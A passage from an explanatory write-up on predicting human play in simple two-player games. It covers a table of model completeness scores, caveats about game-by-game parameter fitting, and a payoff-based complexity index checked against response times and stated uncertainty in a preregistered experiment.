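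| Level 1, noise, risk aversion | None | 82% |
| Level 2, noise, risk aversion, separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | None | 86% |
| Level 2, noise, risk aversion | Own noise | 87% |
| Level 1, noise, risk aversion | Own noise | 91% |
| Level 2, noise, risk aversion, separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | Own noise and those beliefs | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, noise, risk aversion, separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | Own noise, those beliefs and the mixture | 97% |

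Even 22% may overstate how well Nash equilibrium predicts play. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) reported that the squared error of Nash equilibrium was 0.1625, compared with 0.0875 for random guessing, because it usually predicts that everyone will make the same choice. They therefore based its completeness only on how much of the variation between games it explained.

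A model that assumes one step of reasoning, some noise and some risk aversion, with the same few parameters in every game, achieves most of the improvement in predicting play. Most of the remaining improvement comes from letting people's sensitivity to payoffs vary between games. The fitted models also imply that people expect their opponents to be much less sensitive to payoffs than they are themselves. Wright and Leyton-Brown had found the same with quantal level-k.

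The 96% and 97% need some caution, because setting parameters game by game makes a model far less restrictive. If a network can choose both a player's noise and the player's belief about the opponent's noise, the model can match almost any share of choices, unless most people choose an action that is worse under every belief the model allows. The network still had to predict games it had not seen, so it must have found real regularities in how payoffs affect noise. But the score is weak evidence about whether people really take two steps of reasoning.

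The 100% mark also depends on how well the network predicts, but here it is probably close to the true limit. With about 39 choices per game, an observed share would typically differ from a true share of 50% by 8 points through chance alone, and in the 2024 version the network's typical error is about 8.5 points. This limit applies only to predicting averages from payoffs, for people recruited online. Zhu and colleagues studied differences between games, not between people, so a model that fits the average may describe few individuals. As with choices13k, part of what the network predicts could be how often online participants are inattentive.

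### What makes a game complex

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned about noise, so they looked for features of the payoff table that predict it. They used a form of regression that drops features with little predictive value, and combined the rest into an index of complexity. According to the weights in the 2024 version, an equilibrium that gives both players their highest possible payoffs makes a game much simpler. These features make it more complex:

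- The player's highest possible payoff is larger than the opponent's.
- The player's payoffs vary a lot.
- More rounds of working out best responses are needed before the answer settles.
- The two actions are hard to compare, because each is better in a different column.

Zhu and colleagues measure the last of these by excess dissimilarity. They average the absolute difference between the two actions' payoffs across the columns, then subtract the absolute difference between the actions' average payoffs. In the game above, the payoffs differ by 17 in column C and 15 in column D, an average of 16, and the average payoffs differ by 1, so the excess dissimilarity is 15. It would be zero if one action were better in both columns.

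Together the features explain only about a third of the variation in the noise that the network assigned to different games. The index had a correlation of 0.21 with how long people took to choose. People also responded less to differences in expected payoff in games with a high index, but this was partly guaranteed, because Zhu and colleagues built the index from estimates of how weakly people respond.

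They therefore preregistered a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants. After each choice, people also stated how certain they were that it was their best decision. The index, fixed beforehand, again predicted weaker responses to payoffs and longer response times (correlation 0.23), and it also predicted greater uncertainty (0.24). These correlations are modest, since 0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variation between games, but they are useful evidence because response times and stated doubts played no part in building the index. People who find a game hard take longer, feel less sure, and respond less to the payoffs.
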